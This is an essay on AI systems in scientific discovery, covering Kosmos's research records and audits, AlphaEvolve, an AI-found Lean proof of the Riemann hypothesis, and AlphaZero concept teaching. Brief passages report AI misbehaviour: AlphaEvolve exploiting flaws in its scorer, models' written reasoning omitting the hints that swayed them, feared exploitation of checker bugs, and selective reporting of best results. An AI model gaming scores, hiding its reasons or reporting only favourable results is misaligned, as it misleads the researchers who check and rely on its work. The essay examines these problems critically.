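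The modules are usually agents, which are language models that can take actions such as running code or opening papers. In Claude Science, a workbench that Anthropic sells to researchers, a main agent divides the work among other agents, and a reviewer agent checks citations and calculations, according to Quartz (2026). The language models are still opaque, but the hope is that a scientist can check their work, much as the head of a laboratory can check a student's notebook without knowing how the student's brain works.

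### One finding from question to report

Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, keeps an unusually complete record of its work (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025, *Kosmos*). A scientist supplies a dataset and an objective. Kosmos then works in cycles of up to ten tasks, assigning each to one of two kinds of agent. One analyses data and returns a notebook, a file containing code and its results. The other reads papers and returns a summary with citations. Kosmos adds summaries of the agents' output to a shared record and uses it to choose the next tasks. This record, which the paper calls a "world model", is an organised store of findings and does not learn to predict its environment. After up to 12 hours, Kosmos writes three or four reports in which every statement links to a notebook or a paper.

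In one run, neuroscientists asked why ageing harms neurons in the entorhinal cortex, where the tangles of Alzheimer's disease first appear, more than similar neurons elsewhere in the cortex. The finding developed as follows:

| Part | Task | What it passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | Set the objective | The question, and gene activity in brain cells from mice aged 6 to 28 months |
| Data analysis | Compare the two groups of neurons in old mice | A notebook: the gene *Atp10a* is more active in entorhinal neurons |
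| Literature search | Find out what *Atp10a* does | A cited summary: it makes a flippase, a protein that moves certain fats to the inner side of the cell membrane |
| Data analysis | Look for changes with age | A notebook: *Atp10a* becomes less active in ageing entorhinal neurons |
| Data analysis | Test whether other flippases make up for this | A notebook: nine others decline too |
| Hypothesis | Explain the decline's effect | Text: a fat called phosphatidylserine stays on the neuron's surface, where it signals immune cells to eat the neuron |
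| Data analysis | Look at the brain's immune cells | A notebook: genes for detecting and eating such cells become more active |
| Report | Combine the results | Statements linked to the notebooks and papers |

Mitchener and colleagues found the same changes, though smaller, in another group's mouse data. In human brains, flippase genes were less active in the entorhinal cortex at an early stage of Alzheimer's disease, but not in a region the disease reaches later.

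All of this evidence concerns gene activity. It doesn't show that phosphatidylserine builds up on the neurons or that immune cells eat them because of it, and ageing could produce the two changes without one causing the other. This gap is easy to find because the system records the measurements in notebooks, separately from the hypothesis. Researchers could test the hypothesis by restoring flippase activity in old mice and counting the surviving neurons.

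### Audits of the results

Mitchener and colleagues also took 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and asked scientists to judge whether each was true, by redoing the analysis or searching the literature themselves. The percentages they report work out at these numbers of statements:

| Kind of statement | Accurate | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
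| Synthesis | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

The synthesis statements, which interpret the data and literature together, matter most for discovery and were the least reliable. With only 19 of them, their true accuracy rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos often mistakes statistical significance for scientific importance. A finding that depends on more statements is also more likely to contain an error. If eight data-analysis statements each had an independent 85.5% chance of being true, all eight would be true only about 29% of the time.

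The scientists did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, so the audit measured whether its statements were true, not whether the cited sources supported them. A specific record made another of Kosmos's findings easier to check. Kosmos proposed that a DNA variant affects a heart-protecting protein by disrupting a site where a small RNA molecule attaches. Because Kosmos had named the variant, Mitchener and colleagues could look up its position, and they found that databases predict no such site there.

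*Kosmos* was written mostly by the system's makers and their collaborators. *When AI Does Science* (2025) reports an outside test of three Kosmos hypotheses about how cells respond to radiation. One held up, as the activity of *CDO1*, a gene that researchers in this field don't usually consider, strongly predicted differences in the response. The other two failed. Three hypotheses are too few to estimate a success rate, but the failures are consistent with the low score for synthesis.

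In 2025 Ziming Luo and colleagues tested more directly whether a record helps people find errors. They examined two open-source systems that run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) lists the four faults they found: choosing favourable test problems, letting test data leak into training, misusing measures of success, and trying many versions but reporting only the best. Readers could easily miss all four in the finished papers. For example, if 20 equally good versions have scores that typically vary by one point by chance, the best will look nearly two points better than average. Readers can discover this from a log of all 20 scores, but not from a paper that reports only one.

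Luo and colleagues assembled a balanced set of sound and faulty cases, some created deliberately. According to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), audits based on the paper alone were right 53.7% of the time, hardly better than guessing, compared with 81.5% for audits that also used the logs and code. This is good evidence that records are useful, although nearly a fifth of the verdicts were still wrong. The same paper also cites an earlier audit by Joeran Beel and colleagues, in which five of twelve experiments failed and four of seven manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers.

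*Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a survey that found that released systems rarely provide the intermediate outputs, logs and random seeds needed to audit a result.

Kosmos's results include a possible case of reporting the best of many attempts. While studying a DNA variant that protects against type 2 diabetes, Kosmos searched several databases for links between five nearby genes and 12 transcription factors whose binding the variant might affect. It found one significant link, to the transcription factor ATF3, with a p-value of 0.042. With 12 independent tests and no real links, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 46%. Kosmos may have run a different number of tests, and other data support the role of one of the genes. But someone who read only the final statement about ATF3 would not know that Kosmos had also looked for links to other transcription factors.

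### Programs as the output

Program search produces a program that people can read. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in December 2023, works somewhat like the evolutionary search for equations. It gives a language model some of the best programs so far, and the model writes a new version. A separate program runs and scores each new version and stores the good ones for the next round.

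One problem FunSearch worked on was finding large cap sets. A cap set is a set of points in an *n*-dimensional grid, with three possible values for each coordinate, in which no three points lie on a line. Lines may wrap around from one edge of the grid to the other. FunSearch's program gives every point a score and adds points in order of score, skipping any that would complete a line. In eight dimensions, it found a set of 512 points, while the largest previously known set had 496.

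While reading the program for a related construction, the researchers noticed a symmetry that was not spelled out in the language model's output. The program treated 12 coordinates as four groups of three, and cycling the three coordinates within any group left the set unchanged. The researchers then searched only for sets with this symmetry, which made the search much smaller. The size of the largest cap set grows roughly as *Cⁿ*, and the sets they found raised the proven lower limit on *C* from 2.2180 to 2.2202.

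AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's 2025 successor to FunSearch, can change much larger programs. One of its best-known results is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work. AlphaEvolve found it by improving a program that searches numerically for such methods. A mathematician can read the program and check the method by expanding the algebra, but neither the program nor the method explains why 48 multiplications are enough.

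On some other problems, AlphaEvolve's output did give people ideas. The mathematician Terence Tao used it with another DeepMind system to study Nikodym sets, certain sets of points in finite geometry. He reported that the output inspired his new constructions, but he wrote the final proofs himself. Tao and his collaborators also found that AlphaEvolve could get high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring program. People can often notice this by reading the winning code.

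Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, points out that these searches work well because a computer can check each candidate almost immediately and at almost no cost. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, so a program search would have to rely on a simulation or another substitute for the experiment. A program might then score best because of the substitute's errors.

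### Keeping several models that fit

Most scientific models are a different kind of program, which simulates a system from assumptions about its parts. In *Teaching AI to build scientific models*, posted on Anthropic's blog in November 2026, the Tübingen researchers Macke, Gedon and Wahl (2026) describe how AI could help to build such models. They divide the work into building a model, fitting its parameters and interpreting it. The Russian technology site iXBT summarises their account in *ИИ научился самостоятельно создавать научные модели* ("AI has learned to create scientific models on its own").

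Their example is Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the nerve impulse. Cambridge University's computer was out of service in 1951, so Huxley spent more than three weeks working through the equations on a mechanical calculator. The equations fitted the measurements when one variable was raised to the fourth power. The two men guessed that several charged particles had to move before a channel in the cell membrane could open. Decades later, biologists found that a related potassium channel has four identical parts around a central pore.

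Fitting is the most automated stage. If θ stands for the parameters and *x* for the data, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each parameter setting after seeing the data:

p(θ | x) ∝ p(x | θ) · p(θ)

Here p(θ) is how plausible the setting was beforehand, and p(x | θ) is how probable the data would be if that setting were correct. For many simulations nobody can calculate p(x | θ). Simulation-based inference avoids this calculation by running the model with many settings, about 100,000 for Hodgkin and Huxley's equations, and training a neural network to infer the settings from the output. The network can then analyse a new experiment in seconds. It gives a range of plausible settings instead of a single best one, since several may fit the data equally well.

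Macke and colleagues would extend this to the equations themselves. An AI agent would receive a description of the system and some data, propose several models, write code for them, compare the simulations with the data and revise the models. It would prefer simple models unless a complicated one fitted much better. For a model M, Bayes' rule can express this preference as

p(M | x) ∝ p(M) · ∫ p(x | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ

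The integral averages the fit over all the settings the model allows. Suppose a second model fits no better than the first and has an extra parameter that works only within a tenth of its possible range. Its average fit is about a tenth as good, so it scores lower even without an added penalty for length.

They propose keeping all the models that fit reasonably well. If the models predict the same response to an intervention, scientists have more reason to trust that prediction. If the predictions differ, the intervention is an experiment worth doing. For example, the three arrangements in the previous section predict different results from silencing genes A and B, so that experiment would distinguish between them.

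The history of the fourth power suggests why this could help. Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that a fifth or sixth power might have fitted better but was not worth the complication, so the match with the channel's four parts was partly luck. In 1960 Kenneth Cole and John Moore held the nerve membrane at a strongly negative voltage before measuring the potassium current. The current started later than the fourth power predicted, and they needed a 25th power to fit it. The channel doesn't have 25 parts, and physiologists now think each of its four parts goes through several changes before the channel opens. A scientist who had kept models with several powers could have looked for the conditions in which their predictions differed most.

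According to Macke and colleagues, researchers have tested such systems mainly on problems with known answers. Agreement among the models could also be misleading, because an agent can keep only models it has proposed. If none of them includes a certain ion channel, they may all make the same wrong prediction. This is a serious concern for models of the fruit fly's brain, which has more than 100,000 neurons and allows a huge number of possible explanations.

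### Written reasons and real causes

The programs in a research record are stronger evidence of how a result arose than the reasons written beside them, because anyone with the data can rerun the code that produced a number. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) warns that generated code can run without errors while carrying out the wrong algorithm, but a reader can find that mistake in the code itself.

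An agent's written explanation of why it chose a hypothesis may leave out what influenced the choice. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. These models are now old, and the rates depend on the task. In December 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that reading a model's reasoning revealed misbehaviour much better than watching its actions alone, and that most leading models were fairly, but not perfectly, easy to monitor this way.

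Written reasoning is therefore useful but incomplete evidence. In the Kosmos example, the record suggests that the system chose *Atp10a* because of the difference in activity. The language model might also have favoured the gene because its training data included similar theories about Alzheimer's disease. Researchers could test this by replacing the gene names with codes and checking whether the system still chose the same gene.

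### Records that are too long to check

An average Kosmos run produces 42,000 lines of code in 166 analyses and draws on 1,500 papers. Mitchener and colleagues assume that an expert needs 15 minutes to read a paper. At that rate, reading the papers alone would take 375 hours, more than two months of full-time work. The final reports are much shorter, but each finding still contains about 25 claims. Mitchener and colleagues say that no automated method can reliably judge whether a claim is accurate, new and important.

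One response is to give most files an identifier and a digital fingerprint, which would reveal later changes, and to attach fuller evidence only to selected claims. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) suggests this approach but acknowledges that it does not correct a bad method of evaluation.

Another response is to have AI agents read the record. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a test on an astronomy dataset with 50 claims from each of three systems: DiscoveryAgent, Kosmos and a plain coding agent. The researchers altered 25 claims from each system to exaggerate the results, then asked an auditing agent to find the altered claims and cite evidence from the record. Auditing was more accurate with DiscoveryAgent's records than with those of the other two systems. This suggests that how a record is organised matters, as well as how complete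 it is. However, DiscoveryAgent's makers ran the test, and inserted exaggerations may be easier to find than a system's natural mistakes. An auditing agent is also opaque. A scientist can check the evidence it cites for an error, but can't easily check that it has found every error.

### Who chooses the question

A record can make every step clear without explaining the choice of question. Kosmos's direction depends on how the scientist words the objective, and separate runs may not reach the same discoveries. For some datasets, preparing the data differently changed what it focused on. Its record shows which analyses it ran, but the accuracy audit did not assess whether others would have been more useful. It also tends to invent unusual measures that are often statistically sound but hard to interpret.

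*Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) argues that most systems start from a question, a set of variables and a test of success that people have already chosen. A system can search thoroughly within those limits and still miss the answer. If a plant's growth depends on a nutrient that nobody measured, further analysis of the recorded variables will not identify it.

The physicist Matthew Schwartz described the same difficulty as a user of Claude, with which he reported producing 36 manuscripts in 18 fields within three months. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist* reports his view that the results were often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable. An ecologist told him that one finding would probably "be met with a shrug", then helped him turn it into a better model. Schwartz said he could judge Claude's claims in his own field but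 tended to agree with them in unfamiliar ones. A readable record is of limited use to someone in that position, who may understand every step without knowing which one a specialist would question.

Researchers may also become less able to ask such questions if they no longer do the work themselves. The Transmitter's *Models at the speed of thought* argues that building a model piece by piece forces theorists to understand it and exposes gaps in their reasoning, and that trainees are most at risk of losing this. Huxley spent three weeks on calculations that a computer can now do in seconds. A student who receives the finished equations from an agent could still learn a great deal by changing the fourth power to a third or a fifth, predicting the effect on the current, and running the simulation.

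## Correct results that people cannot follow, and attempts to teach them

A research system's record can be complete and still contain claims that nobody has checked. But a computer can check every step of a formal proof, which is written in a language such as Lean. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. He published about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, but no ordinary paper, and he admitted that he did not yet fully understand the argument.

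### The hypothesis and its proof

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula, the area under the curve 1/ln t, gives 78,628. Bernhard Riemann connected the errors in such estimates to the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which mathematicians can extend to nearly all complex numbers s. In 1859 he conjectured that, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, every number at which this function equals zero has a real part of ½. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that, if Riemann was right, the error in the number of primes below x is less than √x · ln x / 8π for every x above 2,657. For a million, that limit is about 550.

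*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, describes the argument as one hard estimate followed by two steps that mathematicians understand well. The estimate concerns sums such as

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y ln y + (1 + γ)y

where n runs up to y, Λ(n) is ln p if n is a power of a prime p and zero otherwise, and γ is about 0.577. The proof shows that certain combinations of these sums never rise much above √y throughout very long stretches of numbers.

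A zero with a real part of 0.6 would make the sums swing in proportion to y^0.6, which eventually outgrows √y. When y is ten billion, y^0.6 is a million and √y is 100,000. The estimate therefore rules out zeros with a real part above ½. The zeros that matter come in pairs symmetric about ½, so none can have a real part below ½ either.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the estimate. It relies on theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. The proof applies about √y of them in a row.

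### What Lean's checker establishes

Lean's kernel is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. The same check applies whether a step came from a person, a language model or a lucky guess. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that the kernel is an older and more literal kind of computing than a language model, so this is not a case of one fallible AI approving another's work.

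The kernel does not check whether the statement at the top of the file means what people think it means. If a programmer had accidentally defined ζ(s) as 1 for every s, the function would have no zeros, and a proof that all its zeros lie in the right place would be valid but worthless. Alpöge's proof uses a statement that was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll describe how they and their collaborators put it into Lean in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, two files contain Alpöge's whole claim. One states four propositions, and the other proves them and Mathlib's version of the hypothesis.

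On 21 November the Mathlib Initiative and the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the groups ran several independent checkers on an exported copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

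Joachim Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that a single kernel was no longer enough because AI models became very good that year at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof, though Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being asked to. Using several checkers helps because they are unlikely to share a bug, but they could still be based on the same misunderstanding of Lean's logic. Breitner's program, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. People still have to trust the computer that runs it, but an undetected error would now require several unlikely failures at once.

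The theorems cover ζ and a related family, the Dirichlet L-functions, but not the wider families to which mathematicians would like to extend them. iXBT reported that a few of the extra checks run by Andrew Sutherland of MIT were still going on 22 November, and that the finished ones had found no errors. As of early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules date from before AI, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

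On 29 November the organisation Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to one of the wider families. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* ("Proof of the Riemann hypothesis shortened by 99.6%") explains that the new code passes the checker but takes three outside theorems as axioms. The checker accepts any axioms it is given, so somebody must still confirm that these three match the published theorems.

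### From code to explanation

Alpöge's note said that a written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, but on 23 November he said that this figure had been a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages. Neither figure is a good measure of how hard the mathematics is, since Alpöge also said that most of the material was probably unnecessary.

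He was right that the code could be much shorter. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two new versions, made with Claude. One has about 76,000 lines, 99.6% fewer than the original, and Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that both prove the same results. An AI can make large cuts to a formal proof because the checker rejects any change that breaks it. The other version, designed to be easier to read, has about 300,000 lines, so length is a poor measure of how easy a proof is to follow.

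People have also begun to write the argument in ordinary mathematical language. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo summarised its central part in 15 steps. His longer account, written with help from three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November but still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. Two other accounts run to 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI did much of the work on both, and no independent person has reviewed either in full, according to Root.cz.

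A team in Zagreb led by Siniša Slijepčević concentrated on the hardest part of the proof. In *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* ("A great success for a science faculty professor"), published on the Croatian education site srednja.hr, he said that at least ten accounts appeared within a day of the announcement but covered only 15–20% of the proof. They left out the construction of the "theta tower", which seems to contain the most valuable ideas. Several dozen AI agents spent four days working through it, while mathematicians sent hundreds of prompts to keep them on track.

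The Zagreb team also recognised results by two Croatian mathematicians, Marko Tadić and Goran Muić, in some of the key steps. The code used their ideas without naming them. An ordinary paper would have cited their work, and readers could have gone to it for an explanation.

Slijepčević thinks that a professional mathematician could now check the whole proof without a computer but would probably need several years. He and others are looking for a simpler proof. In December Olga Holtz published a short derivation called *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026), which builds on the work of Alpöge, Sernau and Rubinstein. It relies on an arithmetic bound that it does not prove, so readers must look elsewhere for part of the difficult mathematics.

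### Why 175,187 files do not help a reader

The original proof is modular in that it is split into 175,187 files, which average about 99 lines and list the other files they use. A reader can therefore trace exactly what any result depends on, through chains of up to 203 files. However, someone who opens a file from the middle of such a chain can verify its steps but will find no indication of what they are for.

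The files may not even have clear subjects. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* used a classifier to guess which field of mathematics each file belongs to, and its guesses matched a language model's only about half the time. Either method could be at fault, but the files still resemble the subnetworks in Béna and Goodman's experiments, which could have largely separate wiring without each doing an identifiable job. Mathematicians can see every detail of the proof but lack what Creel calls functional transparency, which is knowledge of the high-level rules that the details carry out.

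A small theorem shows what is missing. For every whole number n, n³ − n is divisible by 6. To prove this, a computer can take the six possible remainders when n is divided by 6 and find that it works for each. That proof is complete, but it gives no hint of a reason. Alternatively, we can write

n³ − n = (n − 1) · n · (n + 1)

which is a product of three consecutive numbers. One of any three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 3, and at least one is even, so the product is a multiple of 6. This version gives a reason, and the reason applies elsewhere. Among four consecutive numbers, one is a multiple of 3, one is a multiple of 4 and another is even, so their product is always divisible by 24.

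A lemma is a smaller result that helps to prove a larger one, such as the fact that one of any three consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of 3. A good lemma is much shorter to state than to prove, so people can use it without going through its proof each time. It is also useful outside the argument it was first needed for. Dividing code into files of convenient length doesn't produce lemmas like this.

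Mathematicians who use Lean often plan large projects with a blueprint, a map of the statements in a proof and how they depend on one another. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes one for the prime number theorem, which is about how primes become rarer among larger numbers. Volunteers with a few free hours could choose one statement and prove it without mastering the rest. Blueprints usually come before the code, and mathematicians choose the statements, but readers of the Riemann proof are having to draw its blueprint afterwards.

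*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* is an attempt at this. It reduces the proof to 14 named components, averaging about 12,500 files each, and separates the hard estimate from its consequences. A computer has checked, as a separate theorem, that the estimate implies the hypothesis. A specialist in analysis can study that part without knowing anything about theta lifts. The theorem is also reusable, because an easier proof of the estimate would immediately give an easier proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

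Naming the hard component does not explain it, however, and the division into components is only one interpretation of the proof, made by people who did not write it. A good set of lemmas for the theta tower may not exist yet. If mathematicians find one, they will probably recognise it because the lemmas also help with other problems.

It is also too early to say what kind of mathematics the proof contains. In March 2026 Terence Tao expected that anyone who solved the problem would first have to invent new mathematics or link two areas that had seemed unrelated. Tony Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can tell, Alpöge's proof did not require new mathematics, and he compares Claude's approach to the deep searches of a chess computer. Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that he generated his map automatically. The theta tower could still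 turn out to be the kind of new connection Tao expected.

### Whether a proof has to be understood

Proofs that nobody has read are becoming common. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results produced by AI. The newsletter Understanding AI counted 706 results, while The Next Web reported 722 papers. Neal McBurnett downloaded every formal proof in the collection and confirmed that each was internally consistent, but he writes in *After the heroes* (2026) that he did not understand any of them. Machines can establish results faster than people can understand them, which some writers call the legibility problem.

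Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* observes that for most of history people could check a proof only by following its reasoning, so whoever became convinced that a theorem was true also learned why. With Lean, people can become convinced without learning why. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has long promoted Lean, said of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

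Tao proposed a response before this proof appeared. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians in the summer of 2026, he argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for digesting proofs. By this he means explaining, refereeing and publishing them, and finally "canonicalization", in which a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". The factorisation of n³ − n is the right proof in this sense, and the check of six remainders is a typical first proof. Tao's proposal seems sensible if AI makes first proofs easy to produce. Universities and journals would have to reward work that they have usually treated as secondary.

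The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further, holding that a proof must be intelligible to people. Alpöge's code gives excellent grounds for believing the theorem, but by that standard it might not count as a proof until somebody can follow it. The position fits Duede's account of the knot theorem, which people justified with a proof they understood, whereas in the Riemann case the computer check is the justification. Whether the new write-ups qualify depends on what "intelligible" requires. They may already qualify if it is enough that a mathematician could read the proof in several years, but probably not if a mathematician must be able to see why the theorem is true.

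Other people think that certainty is valuable whether or not anyone understands the proof. Hundreds of papers show what follows if the Riemann hypothesis or its generalisations are true, and their conclusions no longer depend on that assumption. For example, in 1976 Gary Miller devised a test for prime numbers that was certain to work only if a generalised Riemann hypothesis held. Eric Bach later showed that, under this assumption, a computer needs to try only numbers up to 2(ln n)² to test whether n is prime. If n has about 100 digits, that is roughly 106,000 trials. A programmer who uses this limit needs to know that the theorem is true but doesn't need to understand theta lifts. The practical gain here is small, because mathematicians have had other reliable tests since 2002, but the same reasoning applies to many theorems about primes.

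Certainty can also matter to the person who found the proof. In December 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean users to check a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen, because he was not completely sure of the argument. Volunteers confirmed the crucial part within about six months, and Scholze said their work also helped him see why the proof succeeded. The volunteers had to work out how to divide the argument sensibly as they formalised it. When an AI writes millions of lines by itself, people do not automatically gain that understanding.

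Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a draft of a rival proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about 900 pages long, which Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Understanding AI reports that mathematicians were still working through it. Masullo's draft might explain the theorem but could contain a mistake, whereas Alpöge's code is almost certainly correct but explains little. According to IBTimes Australia, James Maynard of Oxford was "super excited" about the result but called it "slightly unsatisfying" that AI had produced the proof.

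The disagreement is partly about what mathematics is for. Hardly any specialists doubted the Riemann hypothesis, so confirming it changed their beliefs much less than an explanation could. If specialists were evenly divided on a question, an unreadable proof would be far more informative.

### Gravitational-wave detectors designed by AI

Physicists face a similar difficulty with equipment. A gravitational wave is a ripple that stretches space in one direction and squeezes it in another. To detect one, the LIGO observatories in the United States split a laser beam, send the halves along two perpendicular tunnels four kilometres long and recombine them. A passing wave changes the lengths of the tunnels by much less than the width of a proton, which slightly alters the recombined light.

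In 2025 Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published a computer search for better detectors in *Physical Review X*. Their program starts with a general layout of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters that can become many different detectors, depending on settings such as how much light each mirror reflects. It then adjusts all the settings to reduce the simulated noise, within realistic limits on laser power and materials.

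Some of the resulting designs could observe up to 50 times the volume of space that the best existing detector plans could. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, they could see up to about 3.7 times as far. Nobody has built one, so the claim depends on the simulation, though physicists know the equations for light and mirrors well. The three researchers worked out the ideas behind some of their best designs, but many still lack a full explanation. They published 50 designs in a public "Detector Zoo" so that others could study the unexplained ones.

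Explaining even one feature can take a long time. Adhikari told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that his team spent months on designs that looked too complicated to make sense. One included a three-kilometre ring in which the light circulated before leaving the detector. The team concluded that the ring probably reduced quantum noise by a principle that Russian physicists had described decades earlier but nobody had tried. As with Tadić and Muić's results in the Riemann proof, people began to understand the machine's output when they recognised older human work in it.

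An engineer needs an explanation more than a programmer who only wants to use a theorem does. A real mirror never has exactly the reflectivity in the design, so the builder must know which errors would ruin the detector. Simulations can identify those errors for one design by changing each part in turn. But a change of budget or site might require a new layout, and knowing what the ring was for helps the engineer design it.

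### Programs that generate whole families of designs

Krenn's group has tried to get more general answers from the computer. *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models* (2024), by Sören Arlt, Krenn and colleagues, describes a model that writes a short program instead of a design for one experiment. The program produces a design for every size of a certain kind of experiment.

One kind of experiment creates particles of light, or photons, in a combined state in which measurements find either all of them in state 0 or all of them in state 1. For four photons, physicists write it as

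(|0000⟩ + |1111⟩) / √2

A layout for four photons might look arbitrary, and a physicist who wanted one for six would have to search again. A program that covers every even number of photons can express a simple rule, which earlier researchers, including Krenn, had already found. The rule is to arrange the photons' paths in a ring, with a source between each pair of neighbouring paths. Each source emits one photon into each of the two paths beside it. Around the ring, sources that make photons in state 0 alternate with sources that make them in state 1.

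The experimenter keeps only the runs in which every path contains exactly one photon. With four paths, this happens if the source between paths 1 and 2 and the source between paths 3 and 4 both fire, which gives 0000. It also happens if the source between paths 2 and 3 and the source between paths 4 and 1 both fire, which gives 1111. Any other pair of sources would put two photons into one path and none into another. The same reasoning works for six paths or 60, so someone who understands the rule can design the larger experiments without a computer.

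Arlt and colleagues trained a language model on artificially generated pairs of programs and the states they produce. Given the first three states in a family, the model proposes a program, which the researchers test on larger cases. The model rediscovered known rules and found some new ones, including rules for states that matter in the physics of materials. It found no general program for many other families, some of which may have no short rule.

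A loop in such a program is much like a good lemma, because one statement covers many cases. This sets meta-design apart from the FunSearch program for cap sets, in which people noticed the useful symmetry only after the search had found a particular solution. A readable rule can still be wrong, since a program that works for 4, 6 and 8 photons could fail for 10. A physicist who can explain why the ring works has better grounds for trusting the rule than one who has only tested more sizes.

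### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In the Riemann proof and the detector designs, experts chose what to study and worked out the ideas for themselves. Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues tried to make a machine's knowledge easier to learn in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (*PNAS*, 2025). AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person.

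AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a list of activations, and a search then compares possible sequences of moves. Schut and colleagues looked for directions in the activations that distinguish the sequence that AlphaZero prefers from a worse one. In simplified form, they chose the list of numbers v that minimises

‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ + 1 for every t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after move t of the better and worse sequences. Minimising ‖v‖₁ sets most entries of v to zero, as the same kind of penalty does in SINDy. Each v is a candidate concept, and the positions that score highly on it serve as examples.

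This produces many candidate concepts, most of which the researchers rejected after applying two filters. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on some of the concept's examples and checked whether it then chose better moves in other examples. If it improved no more than a version trained on random positions, they discarded the concept. To find concepts that were new to people, they compared the activations from AlphaZero's own games with those from human games and kept the concepts that AlphaZero's games accounted for better.

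In the human test, four leading grandmasters each solved a set of puzzles based on the chosen concepts, studied similar puzzles with AlphaZero's moves, and then solved a new set. The concepts had no names, and nobody explained them in words. All four players scored higher on the new set, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

The result is encouraging but weak evidence of teaching. Each set contained only 12 or 16 puzzles. If a player can solve 40% of such puzzles, his scores on two sets of 12 would typically differ by about 20 points by luck alone, so the smaller gains could easily have been chance. If every player were equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would improve one time in 16. The study also had no control group, such as players who practised on the same puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's answers. The grandmasters may partly have got used to the puzzles, and they may also have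 learned to look for surprising moves in general rather than the particular concepts. A study could separate these explanations by teaching one concept to half the players and a different concept to the rest, then testing everyone on both.

Go provides evidence on a larger scale. In a 2023 *PNAS* paper, Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. After Go programs surpassed people in 2016, the professionals made better decisions and played new moves more often. Many had started to train with such programs, so they very probably learned from them. These records cannot show how much the players understood and how much they memorised.

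Teaching working scientists is harder to test than teaching chess players. A researcher can mark a chess player's answer by comparing it with AlphaZero's move, but a biologist's answer may take months of laboratory work to check. Most accounts of scientists learning from AI describe individual cases, such as Tao's use of AlphaEvolve's output, without a comparison group.

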